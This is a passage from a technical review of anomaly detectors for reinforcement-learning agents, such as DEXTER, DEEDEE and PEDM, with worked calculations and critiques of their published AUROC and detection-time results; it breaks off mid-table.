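According to *Unsupervised Feature Construction for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2025), tsfresh combines 63 methods of describing a series. Some ignore the order of the values. *Distributed and parallel time series feature extraction for industrial big data applications* (2016) lists several of these, including the maximum, mean, median and standard deviation. Others depend on the order, such as autocorrelations at several lags and Fourier coefficients, which measure how much of a series consists of slow or fast waves. *Tree-Based Learning on Amperometric Time Series Data Demonstrates High Accuracy for Classification* (2023) also mentions autoregression coefficients, which estimate the φ of an AR process directly.

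The eight made-up numbers used earlier show the difference (calculated here):

| Feature | White order | Correlated order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Share of variance in the slowest wave | 14% | 99% |

The example is slightly misleading, though, because both series contain the same eight values. In a real stream, a window catches only a short stretch of the noise. If the noise drifts slowly, the ten readings in a window lie close together, and the whole group may be far from zero. Even the features that ignore order then change. For noise with a standard deviation of 1 and φ = 0.95, the figures are (calculated here):

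| Property of a ten-step window | White noise | 1-step noise | 2-step noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation of the window's mean | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Average variance inside the window | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

An ordinary feature such as the variance of ten readings is therefore strong evidence of an anomaly on ARTS, the stream of pure noise on which PEDM stayed at chance. Scoring each window by how small its variance is would give an AUROC of about 0.98 for 1-step noise and 0.78 for 2-step noise, counting only windows that lie entirely after the switch (calculated here). Much of DEXTER's advantage over PEDM on ARTS could thus come from looking at ten readings together rather than from its autocorrelation features.

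### How an isolation forest works

Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced the isolation forest, a collection of many random trees, in 2008. To build a tree, the algorithm takes a random sample of the training points, picks a feature at random, and cuts the sample in two at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum. It keeps cutting each part the same way until every point is alone or the tree reaches a set depth. A point far from the others tends to end up alone after few cuts.

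For example, five points might have a single feature with values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The first cut falls somewhere between 1 and 10 and has a 67% chance of landing between 4 and 10, which isolates the 10 immediately. On average, isolating the 10 takes 1.4 cuts and isolating the 3 takes 3.4 (worked out here).

To score a new point, the algorithm passes it down every tree and averages the number of cuts on its path. The usual formula is

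score = 2^(−average path length / c)

where c is the average path length expected for a sample of that size. For a sample of 256 points, c is about 10.2. An average path of 12 cuts gives a score of 0.44, and a path of 4 cuts gives 0.76.

The forest suits DEXTER because it needs no examples of faults and its running time grows only linearly with the amount of data. It also responds to both unusually low and unusually high values. A window whose readings are too similar can therefore get a high score, whereas a PEDM alarm goes off only when errors are too large.

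Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proves that this widely used method is effective at finding geometrically isolated points but notes that its statistical properties are little understood. For DEXTER, this means that a correlated window has to lie away from the normal windows in feature space, and a single feature often won't separate it enough. In a window of ten, white noise has a lag-1 autocorrelation of about −0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.27 (calculated here). The typical value for noise with φ = 0.95 is 0.53, a little over two standard deviations higher, which is unusual but not extreme.

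Having 794 features also makes faults harder to detect, since each cut uses a random one. If 50 of them respond to a fault and a path has eight cuts, only 41% of paths will include a cut on any of those 50 (calculated here). The other paths don't separate the faulty window from normal ones. This may be why DEXTER's AUROC on 1-step ARTS noise is only 0.89, when the variance alone should achieve 0.98, or about 0.95 after allowing for mixed windows just after the switch.

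Dropping the useless features would help, but tsfresh can select features only with labelled examples, which don't exist for faults nobody has seen yet. *Unsupervised Feature Construction for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* therefore keeps the full set.

### The alarm, and its missing false-alarm rate

DEXTER+C adds the CUSUM alarm rule. Nasvytis and colleagues calculate the mean score from half of the held-out normal data and use the other half to set the threshold that 1% of normal episodes should exceed.

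The calibration procedure, as printed, never resets the total to zero. The harm depends on how normal scores behave. If they fluctuate around a constant mean, the omission raises the false-alarm rate in a long episode from 1% to roughly 2%, by this report's calculation.

The effect is much worse if normal scores tend to rise during an episode. Suppose the first 50 steps score 0.3 below the mean and the next 150 score 0.1 above it. Without the reset, the total falls to −15 and climbs back to 0, so its maximum is 0 and the threshold will be close to 0. With the reset, the total stays at 0 for 50 steps and then climbs to 15, so nearly every normal episode triggers an alarm. If scores tend to fall instead, omitting the reset does little harm.

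Setting a threshold that only 1% of normal episodes exceed also requires about a hundred calibration episodes, and the paper doesn't give the number used. When Aljaafari and colleagues later repeated the comparison, they trained every detector on 45 episodes. With about half that many calibration episodes, 22, the best available threshold is roughly the highest total among them, and a new normal episode has a 1 in 23 chance, or about 4%, of exceeding it.

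Nasvytis and colleagues set a target false-alarm rate of 1% for DEXTER+C and PEDM+C but don't report a measured rate. Running the published program on fresh normal episodes would provide one. Until someone reports it, the detection times are hard to interpret, because a detector that often raises false alarms will also appear to detect faults quickly.

### Results on correlated noise

On ARTS, where DEXTER's AUROCs were 0.89 and 0.83, DEXTER+C raised an alarm after an average of 19.8 steps with 1-step noise and 28.0 with 2-step noise. The control tasks gave these AUROCs:

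| Benchmark and task | Light, 1-step | Light, 2-step | Medium, 1-step | Medium, 2-step | Strong, 1-step | Strong, 2-step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARNO Cartpole | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| ARNO Acrobot | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| ARNO Reacher | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| ARNS Cartpole | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
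| ARNS Reacher | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

DEXTER averages 0.83 on ARNO and 0.70 on ARNS (calculated here), compared with 0.59 and 0.57 for PEDM. On ARNO, where the noise affects only the sensors, DEXTER mostly improves as the noise gets stronger. This makes sense because its features describe the whole reading, and light noise is a small part of that. The rest is the true movement of the cart or arm, which is strongly correlated over time even when nothing is wrong.

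On Cartpole and Acrobot, DEXTER+C took between 8.0 and 42.5 steps on average to raise an alarm. The fastest result, 8.0 steps on Acrobot with strong 1-step noise, is shorter than the window. Acrobot has several sensors whose noise changes at the same moment, so half a window might be enough. But false alarms would also shorten the average, and the paper gives no way to separate the two effects.

DEXTER does worst on Reacher. On ARNO, its AUROC for 1-step noise rises from 0.67 to 0.97 as the noise gets stronger, but for 2-step noise it stays between 0.60 and 0.63. This is odd because DEXTER detects 2-step noise almost as well as 1-step noise on the other two tasks. Ten readings hold enough evidence, since the two-feature successor that Aljaafari and colleagues built does much better on Reacher with the same window length.

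The detection times for 2-step noise on this task are 72.1, 197.1 and 110.6 steps for light, medium and strong noise, although the AUROCs are nearly the same. The two-sided AUROC may explain this mismatch. If DEXTER's scores fell during the anomaly with medium noise, the true AUROC would be 0.37, which the paper would report as 0.63, but the CUSUM total would hardly rise, which would delay detection.

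On ARNS, where the noise enters the state itself, the order is reversed. DEXTER is close to chance on Reacher with 1-step noise (0.51 to 0.56), and DEXTER+C almost never raises an alarm, taking 194 to 199 steps. With 2-step noise, the AUROCs are 0.62 to 0.70 and the alarms come after 61 to 95 steps. Nasvytis and colleagues don't explain this. The arm may add up the noise it receives, so that its readings already drift smoothly in normal operation. Adding 1-step noise would then make them only a little smoother, while 2-step noise can push the arm back and forth on alternate steps, a more unusual pattern. The order isn't reversed on Cartpole, perhaps because the agent constantly corrects the cart.

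### Two changepoint detectors

Nasvytis and colleagues included two statistical methods for detecting when a stream of data changes. OCD, by Chen, Wang and Samworth, detects a shift in the mean of a stream of Gaussian vectors. It runs likelihood ratio tests for shifts of several sizes in each component separately and combines the results, so it can find a large shift in one sensor or small shifts in many. Chan's detector is for changes that affect only a small fraction of many parallel streams.

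Both changepoint detectors did better than PEDM on ARTS, although Chan's detector, with an AUROC of 0.64 for both kinds of noise, was well behind OCD. Over the 12 ARNO settings on Cartpole and Acrobot, OCD averages 0.73, PEDM 0.55 and DEXTER 0.88 (calculated here). Nasvytis and colleagues describe the changepoint detectors as only marginally better than PEDM on these two tasks, which understates the difference.

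On Reacher, both detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.53 in all 12 settings. Nasvytis and colleagues report that the detectors usually raised an alarm at one of the first steps of the episode, and suggest that shifts in the mean are hard to identify when there are many noisy dimensions.

The arm's normal movement may be a simpler explanation. A test for a shift in the mean assumes that normal readings scatter around a fixed value. The arm swings towards its target from the start, so its joint angles leave their average and stay away from it for many steps, which the test detects as a large shift. If the score then stays high for the rest of the episode, steps before and after the switch get nearly the same scores, and the AUROC is close to 0.5. A trained Cartpole agent keeps its readings near the centre, which fits the assumption better.

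The settings also allow frequent false alarms. Both detectors have a "patience" parameter, the average time to a false alarm on normal data, and Nasvytis and colleagues set it to the average length of an episode. If false alarms come at random at this rate, 63% of normal episodes will contain at least one (calculated here), compared with the 1% target for DEXTER+C. The researchers don't report detection times for the two detectors.

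Engineers who monitor correlated processes usually apply such tests to signed prediction errors, as in Alwan and Roberts' control charts. A dynamics model would remove the arm's predictable swing, leaving the changepoint detector with data closer to the kind it is designed for. Running the detectors on these errors would have made them stronger competitors, but the paper tests them only on the observations.

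### Faults that are not correlated noise

Nasvytis and colleagues also ran DEXTER on the changes to actions, body mass and outside forces that Haider's group had used to test PEDM. There are five kinds of change, each in a minor and a severe version. The AUROCs below are averages over the five (calculated here), and the detection times are ranges:

| Task and size of change | PEDM, AUROC | DEXTER, AUROC | PEDM+C, steps to alarm | DEXTER+C, steps to alarm |
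| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cartpole, severe | 0.96 | 0.62 | 1.1–2.9 | 50.4–200.0 |
| Reacher, severe | 0.89 | 0.68 | 52.7–201.0 | 52.1–129.9 |
| Cartpole, minor | 0.65 | 0.75 | 76.3–200.0 | 42.1–48.2 |
| Reacher, minor | 0.64 | 0.73 | 199.3–200.8 | 44.0–53.7 |

On severe changes to Cartpole, PEDM's AUROCs ranged from 0.90 to 1.0 and DEXTER's from 0.55 to 0.71. When a severe outside force pushed the cart, PEDM+C raised an alarm after 1.1 steps on average, while DEXTER+C took 200.0 steps, the maximum.

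Nasvytis and colleagues say they expected this, because DEXTER needs a longer window to extract its features. One step after a fault begins, nine of the ten readings in the window are still normal. PEDM compares a single transition with its prediction, so it can respond at once.

The window can delay detection by up to nine steps, which matters a lot if the pole is about to fall, but this delay doesn't explain an AUROC of 0.62 for a lasting fault. If DEXTER scored at random for nine steps and perfectly for the next 91, its AUROC would be about 0.95 (calculated here).

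A better explanation for the rest is that DEXTER ignores actions. The Cartpole agent corrects even strong disturbances, so only the relation between its pushes and their effects is abnormal, and PEDM checks this relation. DEXTER examines each sensor's readings on their own, and these may look like readings from a normal run in which the agent steers somewhat more.

The results for minor changes are more puzzling, because DEXTER appears to be better at detecting a change of about 1% than a severe one, which should be easier to find. Its AUROCs for the ten minor changes are also nearly the same, from 0.71 to 0.76, regardless of the task or what was changed.

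A trend in the scores over the course of the episode could produce this pattern, as it did for the isolation forest of Haider's group. The cart's starting movement gave that forest an AUROC of 0.23 on minor changes. The two-sided rule would turn this into 0.77, close to DEXTER's average of 0.75. With severe changes, the fault's real effect might raise the later scores and partly cancel the trend, leaving an AUROC nearer to 0.5.

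The detection times fit this suspicion only if DEXTER's scores rise during a normal episode. The missing reset would then cause false alarms soon after the starting movement, at about the same time for every fault. DEXTER+C's average detection times for all ten minor changes lie between 42 and 54 steps. But if the starting movement raises DEXTER's scores, as it did for the other forest, the time trend could still explain the AUROCs but not the alarms. Plotting the average score at each step of a normal episode would show whether the scores rise or start high.

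The ARTS results don't have this problem, because pure noise has no starting movement. Some of the ARNO and ARNS results could include this effect, especially with light noise, but a time trend alone can't explain AUROCs that rise with the noise level and reach 0.97 or 0.99.

### The case for using both detectors

Nasvytis and colleagues conclude that combining DEXTER and PEDM might work best, with PEDM catching large one-step disturbances and DEXTER catching slight ones that persist. For example, a malfunctioning joint or a partly broken lens may have little effect at any one moment but put dangerous strain on a robot over time. They also mention attackers who make time-correlated changes to an agent's observations so that the attack can't be detected from any single step.

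They did not test a combination of the two detectors. The simplest combination would raise an alarm when either detector does. If each has false alarms in 1% of normal episodes, the pair will have them in at most 2%. Setting each threshold for a 0.5% rate would keep the total to at most 1%, but alarms would come somewhat later. For severe changes on Cartpole, PEDM+C raises an alarm after one to three steps, so a slight delay would be acceptable. The case for adding DEXTER is strong for correlated noise but weak for minor changes in the dynamics, where its results may come from the time trend.

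### What DEXTER leaves out

Nasvytis and colleagues list the fixed window as one of DEXTER's limitations. DEXTER can detect some correlations that PEDM misses, but it can still miss those over longer lags. If each noise value depended only on the one ten steps earlier, any ten consecutive readings would be independent, and DEXTER's features would have the same distribution as on white noise (this report's derivation). To address this limitation, the paper proposes using windows of several sizes together.

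Another limit is that the noise on each sensor was always independent of the noise on the others. Real faults often affect many readings together, as when a loose camera mount shifts everything in the image. DEXTER has a separate forest for each number in the observation, so if the noise on two sensors became correlated but each sensor still looked normal alone, the distribution of each forest's scores would not change. The average of the two scores would vary more but keep the same mean. Detecting such a fault requires features computed across sensors, which Nasvytis and colleagues leave to future work.

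All the tests were in simulation, where normal data are plentiful and come from the same environment the agent later runs in. On a real robot, temperature, wear and lighting also change slowly and harmlessly, and these changes could look unusual in any of the 794 features.

Computing the features is also slow. DEXTER needs 13,498 features at every step for a state with 17 numbers, as in Haider and colleagues' version of Reacher. Aljaafari and colleagues measured training times on Pusher, a simulated arm that pushes an object, using 45 episodes of 100 steps. DEXTER took 20 minutes, OCD 15, Chan's detector 6 and PEDM 4. Those episodes contain 450 separate ten-step windows, so each forest had more features than examples. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest selecting the relevant features during operation to save time, but they don't say how to identify them without examples of the fault.

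## Two features instead of 794: DEEDEE

Most of DEXTER's features probably don't respond to any given fault. Aljaafari and colleagues kept the ten-step window and the isolation forests but used only two features. Their detector, DEEDEE, does about as well as DEXTER on correlated noise and trains in about two seconds instead of 20 minutes. Neither feature is an autocorrelation coefficient. The paper doesn't explain why they detect correlated noise, but a short calculation can do so for pure noise.

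### The mean and the similarity

For each sensor, DEEDEE computes the mean of the last ten readings and a similarity between the latest reading and the nine before it. The similarity starts from a sum of squared differences, which this section calls the distance:

d = (x₁₀ − x₁)² + (x₁₀ − x₂)² + … + (x₁₀ − x₉)²

A radial basis function (RBF) kernel then converts the distance into a similarity:

k = s · exp(−d / σ²)

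If all ten readings are equal, d is 0 and k equals s. As the distance grows, k falls towards zero, and σ sets how fast it falls.

Here are two made-up windows of five readings, with s = 1.5 and σ² = 5 (worked out here):

| Readings | Mean | Distance | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1, −0.9, −1.2, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.16 | 8.50 | 0.27 |
| −1.1, −0.9, −1.2, −0.8, −1.0 | −1.00 | 0.10 | 1.47 |

The readings have the same sizes in both windows and differ only in their signs. Both features nevertheless change a lot.

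The scoring works as in DEXTER, but a state with 17 numbers needs 34 features per step instead of 13,498.

Aljaafari and colleagues list s and σ as two extra settings that DEXTER doesn't have, but only σ matters. The setting s multiplies every similarity by the same number, so the forest's random cuts scale with the values.

### Results on correlated noise

The tests used Cartpole and Reacher, with 45 episodes for training each detector and 100 for testing it. These are DEEDEE's AUROCs, with the difference from DEXTER in brackets:

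| Benchmark and task | Light, 1-step | Light, 2-step | Medium, 1-step | Medium, 2-step | Strong, 1-step | Strong, 2-step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARNO Cartpole | 0.90 (+0.09) | 0.84 (−0.01) | 0.96 (+0.07) | 0.89 (−0.01) | 0.93 (0) | 0.87 (−0.03) |
| ARNO Reacher | 0.83 (+0.16) | 0.78 (+0.18) | 0.87 (−0.04) | 0.80 (+0.17) | 0.82 (−0.15) | 0.77 (+0.16) |
| ARNS Cartpole | 0.77 (+0.04) | 0.77 (+0.04) | 0.87 (−0.01) | 0.78 (−0.02) | 0.87 (+0.03) | 0.79 (+0.02) |
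| ARNS Reacher | 0.70 (+0.14) | 0.70 (+0.08) | 0.87 (+0.36) | 0.87 (+0.17) | 0.77 (+0.22) | 0.73 (+0.06) |

According to the paper's text, DEEDEE beats PEDM in all 12 ARNO settings, where the noise affects only the observations, and DEXTER in 7. The correct counts from the paper's results are 11 and 6, because PEDM leads 0.87 to 0.82 on Reacher with strong 1-step noise, and one of the seven wins over DEXTER is a tie at 0.93. On ARNS, where the noise enters the state, DEEDEE beats PEDM in all 12 settings and DEXTER in 10.

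DEEDEE's average lead over DEXTER is 0.05 on ARNO and 0.09 on ARNS, but nearly all of it comes from Reacher. On ARNO, 86% of the lead comes from the three Reacher settings with 2-step noise, where DEXTER was oddly weak. Over the other nine ARNO settings, DEEDEE averages 0.88 and DEXTER 0.87 (calculated here). Two features can therefore replace 794 on these tests, but the results don't show that they are generally better.

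The saving in computation is much clearer. DEEDEE took 2.17 seconds on average to train on 45 episodes of Pusher, about 550 times less than DEXTER and 110 times less than PEDM. The paper doesn't report the time per step during operation. It also announces a version with CUSUM, DEEDEE+C, but gives no detection times for it, so nobody has shown how soon DEEDEE would raise an alarm.

### Why two features are enough for pure noise

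Take noise with a variance of 1 and φ = 0.95, and a window that lies entirely before or entirely after the switch. The figures are (calculated here):

| Property of a ten-step window | White noise | 1-step noise | 2-step noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of the mean | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Expected distance | 18 | 4 | 11 |
| Windows with a distance below 4 | 3% | about two thirds | about 40% |

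As with DEXTER, correlated noise often pushes the window mean far outside its normal range, and the isolation forest responds to that.

The distance changes for a different reason. Let ρₖ be the autocorrelation at lag k and v the variance of the noise. The squared difference between two readings k steps apart then averages 2v(1 − ρₖ), and adding up the nine terms gives

expected distance = 2v(9 − ρ₁ − ρ₂ − … − ρ₉)

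For white noise, every ρₖ is zero and the result is 18v. If the variance stays the same, the expected distance depends only on the sum of the autocorrelations at lags 1 to 9. The similarity therefore measures autocorrelation, although Aljaafari and colleagues describe neither feature as time-related. They are right that DEEDEE ignores the order of the readings, apart from which one came last, but it doesn't need the order to pick up correlation, because correlated readings lie closer together.

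The distance can be rewritten as

d = 10 × (variance inside the window + squared gap between the last reading and the mean)

This makes it closely related to the variance inside the window, which is one of DEXTER's features. By this report's calculations, scoring windows of pure noise by how small their distance is would give an AUROC of roughly 0.9 for 1-step noise and 0.7 for 2-step noise, compared with 0.98 and 0.78 for the variance. Replacing the similarity with the variance might therefore work better, and it would remove the need to choose σ. The published tests don't include this version or ARTS, where one could compare the calculation directly with a measured result.

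Aljaafari and colleagues also ask whether DEEDEE can distinguish between kinds of noise or only detect that noise has appeared. On pure noise, the two features together contain enough information to distinguish them. Louder white noise makes the mean vary more and increases the distance, and quieter white noise does the opposite. Correlated noise of constant size also makes the mean vary more, but it reduces the distance.

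The similarity alone isn't enough to make this distinction. Halving the standard deviation of white noise reduces the expected distance from 18 to 4.5, almost the same as the distance for 1-step noise. The forest also combines both features into one score, so an operator who sees only the alarm can't tell which kind of change caused it.

### Comparison with the published scores

2-step noise changes both features less than 1-step noise does, so it should be harder for DEEDEE to detect. As expected, the AUROC on ARNO is 0.05 to 0.07 lower for 2-step noise in all six pairs. On ARNS it is lower in three pairs and equal in three, but the calculation doesn't cover ARNS, because there the noise passes through the dynamics before the agent observes it.

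Even on ARNO, the calculation leaves out the agent's own motion. A reading that moves steadily by m per step adds 285m² to the distance, or about 18 noise variances if m is a quarter of the noise's standard deviation. The expected distance then rises from 18 to 36 with white noise and from 4 to 22 with 1-step noise (calculated here). The motion also changes the window mean, so an unusual mean is harder to recognize. This may partly explain why DEEDEE does worse on Reacher, with its swinging arm, than on Cartpole.

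Averaging over sensors, by contrast, makes the anomaly easier to detect in these tests. The noise on every sensor becomes correlated at the same step, so in the average score the random differences between sensors partly cancel and the effect of the anomaly remains. A fault in only one of 17 sensors would have a much smaller effect, since its score is only a 17th of the average. Aljaafari and colleagues mention this risk for high-dimensional states but didn't test it.

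### Removing one feature

To check whether both features are necessary, Aljaafari and colleagues repeated the tests with only the mean and with only the similarity. They included the changed dynamics from Haider's group, this time on Pusher and Reacher. The average AUROCs are (calculated here from the published values):

| Tests | Both features | Mean only | Similarity only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
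| ARNO | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ARNS | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Changed dynamics, Pusher | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Changed dynamics, Reacher | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The paper concludes that either feature can do well in some settings but only the combination is reliable. This is a fair summary of the averages, although the mean alone beat the combination in a few of the tests with changed dynamics.

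On ARNO, most of the detector's performance comes from the similarity, which alone matches the full detector in 7 of the 12 settings. The similarity's AUROC is higher for 1-step noise than for 2-step noise in five of the six pairs, as the calculation predicts. The exception is Cartpole with light noise, where the AUROC was 0.70 for 1-step noise and 0.84 for 2-step noise.

The results for the mean fit the calculation less well. On pure noise, the size of the mean alone would give the same AUROCs as the sum of ten readings did earlier, 0.79 for 1-step noise and 0.72 for 2-step noise. On ARNO Cartpole, the version with only the mean scored 0.80 in five of the six settings and 0.87 in the sixth. The 0.80 may reflect something other than the anomaly, since it stayed the same across different noise levels and types of correlation.

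### How much the timing alone could explain

A trend in the scores over time, which may have inflated some of DEXTER's results, could also have inflated DEEDEE's. If the onset is equally likely at every step and the AUROC pools the steps of all episodes, a score that ignores the sensors and only counts the steps since the start has an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83. If the onset is always at least five steps from either end, as in the tests by Nasvytis and colleagues, the AUROC is 0.85 to 0.87 for episodes of 100 to 200 steps. No score that depends only on time can have a higher AUROC (derived here).

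DEEDEE's results on changed dynamics are suspiciously close to this limit. On Pusher, its average AUROC is 0.85 for minor changes and 0.82 for severe ones. A detector that responded to the change itself should do better when the change is severe. Haider and colleagues found the same kind of starting movement on Pusher as on Cartpole. On Pusher, their isolation forest had an average AUROC of only 0.25 for minor changes, which the two-sided rule would turn into 0.75. Aljaafari and her co-authors follow the earlier evaluation closely but don't state whether they apply this rule.

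Timing can't completely explain the ARNO results, because four of them, all on Cartpole, are above 0.87. The consistent gap between 1-step and 2-step noise is stronger evidence, because the episodes are the same up to the switch and any trend over time should affect both equally. But some of DEEDEE's score on ARNO could come from timing, especially on Reacher, where no result is above 0.87. *OOD-RL-Bench* controls for timing by comparing scores after the onset with scores from the same timesteps of fault-free episodes, which the DEEDEE experiments don't do.

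### Tuning and baselines

Aljaafari and colleagues chose σ using a separate set of 100 episodes, more than twice as many as they used for training. They don't say whether these episodes contained anomalies or which metric they optimized. If they chose the σ with the highest AUROC, the episodes must have contained labelled anomalies, and DEEDEE was then tuned using information that wasn't available to the competing detectors.

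The choice of σ could matter quite a lot, because it determines which distances the forest can tell apart. These are the similarities for three distances, measured in noise variances and with s set to 1 (calculated here):

| Distance | σ² = 5 | σ² = 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (typical of 1-step noise) | 0.449 | 0.992 |
| 18 (typical of white noise) | 0.027 | 0.965 |
| 40 (unusually scattered readings) | 0.0003 | 0.923 |

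With σ² = 5, most normal windows have a similarity near zero and correlated windows stand out. With σ² = 500, the largest gaps are between the scattered windows, which is better for detecting a sudden burst of noise. Tuning σ on examples of correlated noise would presumably give a small value. Aljaafari and her co-authors suggest Silverman's rule of thumb as a possible alternative. It sets the width of a kernel from the spread of the data, so it would need only normal runs. Repeating the tests with it would show how much DEEDEE's results depend on the tuning.

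The description of the training data is also unclear. Taken literally, it means that the 45 training episodes were generated the same way as the test episodes, with an anomaly starting partway through each. This may be loose wording, since an isolation forest is meant to learn what normal data look like. If the description is accurate, the forests were trained on correlated windows as well as normal ones, and the comparison doesn't show how any of the detectors would perform after training on normal data alone.

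Two of the scores that the DEEDEE paper lists for DEXTER, a baseline, are almost certainly wrong. For changes in body mass on Reacher, the paper lists 0.85 for the minor change and 0.88 for the severe one, but Nasvytis and colleagues reported 0.71 and 0.73. The other eight DEXTER scores for changed dynamics on Reacher are the same in both papers. The 0.85 and 0.88 are identical to DEXTER's body-mass scores on Pusher in the same table, so they look like a copying error. The error makes DEEDEE look worse by comparison, since DEEDEE scored 0.72 on both changes.

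PEDM's results on Pusher are harder to explain. In the original tests on the same robot, Haider and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.58 for minor changes and 0.85 for severe ones. In the DEEDEE paper, the averages are 0.74 and 0.75, and eight of the ten individual results form pairs in which the minor and severe scores are identical, at exactly 0.80 or 0.50. The size of the change seems to have had almost no effect on PEDM in these tests, unlike in the original ones. Until someone reruns them, DEEDEE's lead over PEDM on Pusher is weak evidence that two features can detect changed dynamics.

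## Delayed observations and gradual faults in a lunar lander benchmark

The scores of DEXTER and DEEDEE may be partly inflated because the anomalous steps always come late in the episode. OOD-RL-Bench, which Emil Mittag, Richard Dazeley and Peter Vamplew published in July 2026, removes this advantage. It also tests delayed observations and gradually changing dynamics, which are deviations that unfold over time but aren't noise. On both, PEDM separated anomalous steps from normal ones better than any other detector in the benchmark, but it hardly ever raised an alarm.

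### The benchmark

In the LunarLander task, a simulated spacecraft must land on a pad. Each observation has eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, one for rate of rotation, and two for whether each leg touches the ground. At each step the agent fires one of three engines or none. Mittag and his co-authors trained a single agent, fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs, and tested them on 20 runs for each of nine anomalies. The anomaly starts at step 166 of a run that lasts up to 500 steps, which leaves at most 334 steps to detect it.

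The observation delay replaced every reading after the onset with one from up to ten steps earlier and left the recorded actions unchanged. Each delayed reading is a genuine reading from normal flight, so a detector that checks one reading at a time has nothing abnormal to detect. The delay was added to finished recordings, so the agent never used the delayed readings to steer. A real lander would, and its poor steering might make the fault easier to notice.

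The gradual drift multiplies each change in the state by a factor that starts at 1 and rises over 200 steps. This happens during the flight, so the agent responds to it. At a severity of 0.8, the factor ends at 2.2, but after ten steps the lander moves only 6% further per step than it should.

None of the nine anomalies is autoregressive noise. The closest is a "correlation break", which shuffles some sensors' readings in time. Like the switch in ARTS, it keeps the values and changes their order, but it has the opposite effect, making smooth movement erratic. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by the same authors, reports an AUROC of 0.932 for PEDM on this anomaly in LunarLander. Prediction error can therefore sometimes detect a change of order. In normal flight the last reading predicts the next one well,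 and after the shuffle it no longer does. In ARTS the normal readings were already unpredictable, so the switch had no accurate predictions to disrupt.

### Where prediction error did best

These are the averages over all nine anomalies. A run without an alarm counts as 334 steps.

| Detector | What it measures | AUROC | Steps to alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PEDM | Distance to the closest predicted next state | 0.874 | 271.9 |
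| Time-series features | Means, spreads and step-to-step changes in recent readings | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | How rare the state is | 0.730 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | How far several models' predictions differ | 0.720 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | How badly a network reconstructs the state | 0.705 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average normal state | 0.649 | 108.9 |
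| Lyapunov divergence | How fast similar trajectories separate | 0.539 | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | Accumulated deviations | 0.495 | 145.5 |

PEDM had the highest AUROC on four anomalies, including the observation delay (0.697) and the gradual drift (0.869). The time-series detector, a simpler method related to DEXTER, scored highest on the three anomalies that corrupt the readings with noise, zeros or shuffling, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on each.

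PEDM can detect a delay because the delay breaks the link between the action and the next state. If the readings are k steps late, PEDM receives the transition from sₜ₋ₖ to sₜ₋ₖ₊₁ together with the action aₜ, although the agent made that transition with the action aₜ₋ₖ. Let B(a) be the change that an action causes. The prediction error is then (worked out here)

B(aₜ₋ₖ) − B(aₜ)

This is zero whenever the two actions are the same, so the delay doesn't show while the lander keeps firing the same engine. Suppose a fraction p of the steps have matching actions and score like normal steps, while the rest score higher than every normal step. The AUROC is then 1 − p/2, and PEDM's 0.697 would correspond to matching actions in 61% of steps.

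The follow-up study supports this explanation. One of its detectors had an AUROC of about 0.68 on delayed LunarLander observations, but only 0.517 when its models didn't receive the action. DEXTER, which also ignores actions, scored 0.508 and PEDM scored 0.733, although DEXTER did better than PEDM on correlated noise.

The result doesn't hold for every task, though. In a small version of the video game Breakout, PEDM scored 0.540 on the delay, while DEXTER+C scored 0.720 and the detector without actions scored 0.662. The delay there must be detectable from something other than the mismatched action.

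Prediction error is well suited to detecting gradual drift for a different reason. The model keeps predicting the normal movement for each action. When the fault multiplies that movement by a factor c, the error is c − 1 times the normal movement, so it grows as the fault worsens. But with a drifting sensor, the error can stay small however wrong the sensor becomes.

A separate test of constant scaling gives an idea of how PEDM's performance improves as the drift proceeds. The third column, calculated here, is the time at which a drift of severity 0.8 would reach the same factor:

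| Severity | Factor | Steps into the drift | PEDM's AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 25 | 0.608 |
| 0.2 | 1.30 | 50 | 0.714 |
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 100 | 0.826 |
| 0.6 | 1.90 | 150 | 0.882 |
| 0.8 | 2.20 | 200 | 0.927 |

If the drift test also used a severity of 0.8, these values average to an AUROC of about 0.84 over the 334 steps, close to the published 0.869. Over the first 50 steps, they would average only about 0.61 (calculated here). The good overall result therefore comes mostly from later in the run, when the lander already moves about twice as far per step as it should.

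### High ranks without an alarm

An AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, whereas an alarm needs a score above the threshold. PEDM and the time-series detector compare as follows on three of the anomalies:

| Anomaly | PEDM, AUROC | PEDM, steps to alarm | Time-series features, AUROC | Time-series features, steps to alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observation delay | 0.697 | 322.8 | 0.533 | 72.6 |
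| Gradual drift | 0.869 | 326.1 | 0.799 | 81.3 |
| Constant scaling | 0.927 | 297.3 | 0.899 | 26.9 |

On gradual drift, a single alarm halfway through one of the 20 runs would be enough to produce PEDM's average of 326.1 steps (calculated here).

OOD-RL-Bench sets PEDM's threshold to the highest score on held-out normal data, so one badly predicted step can determine it. In LunarLander this could be a touchdown, when the velocity changes abruptly. Here is a made-up example in which a touchdown has set the threshold at 9.0:

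| Step | Score in a normal run | Score in a faulty run | Alarm? |
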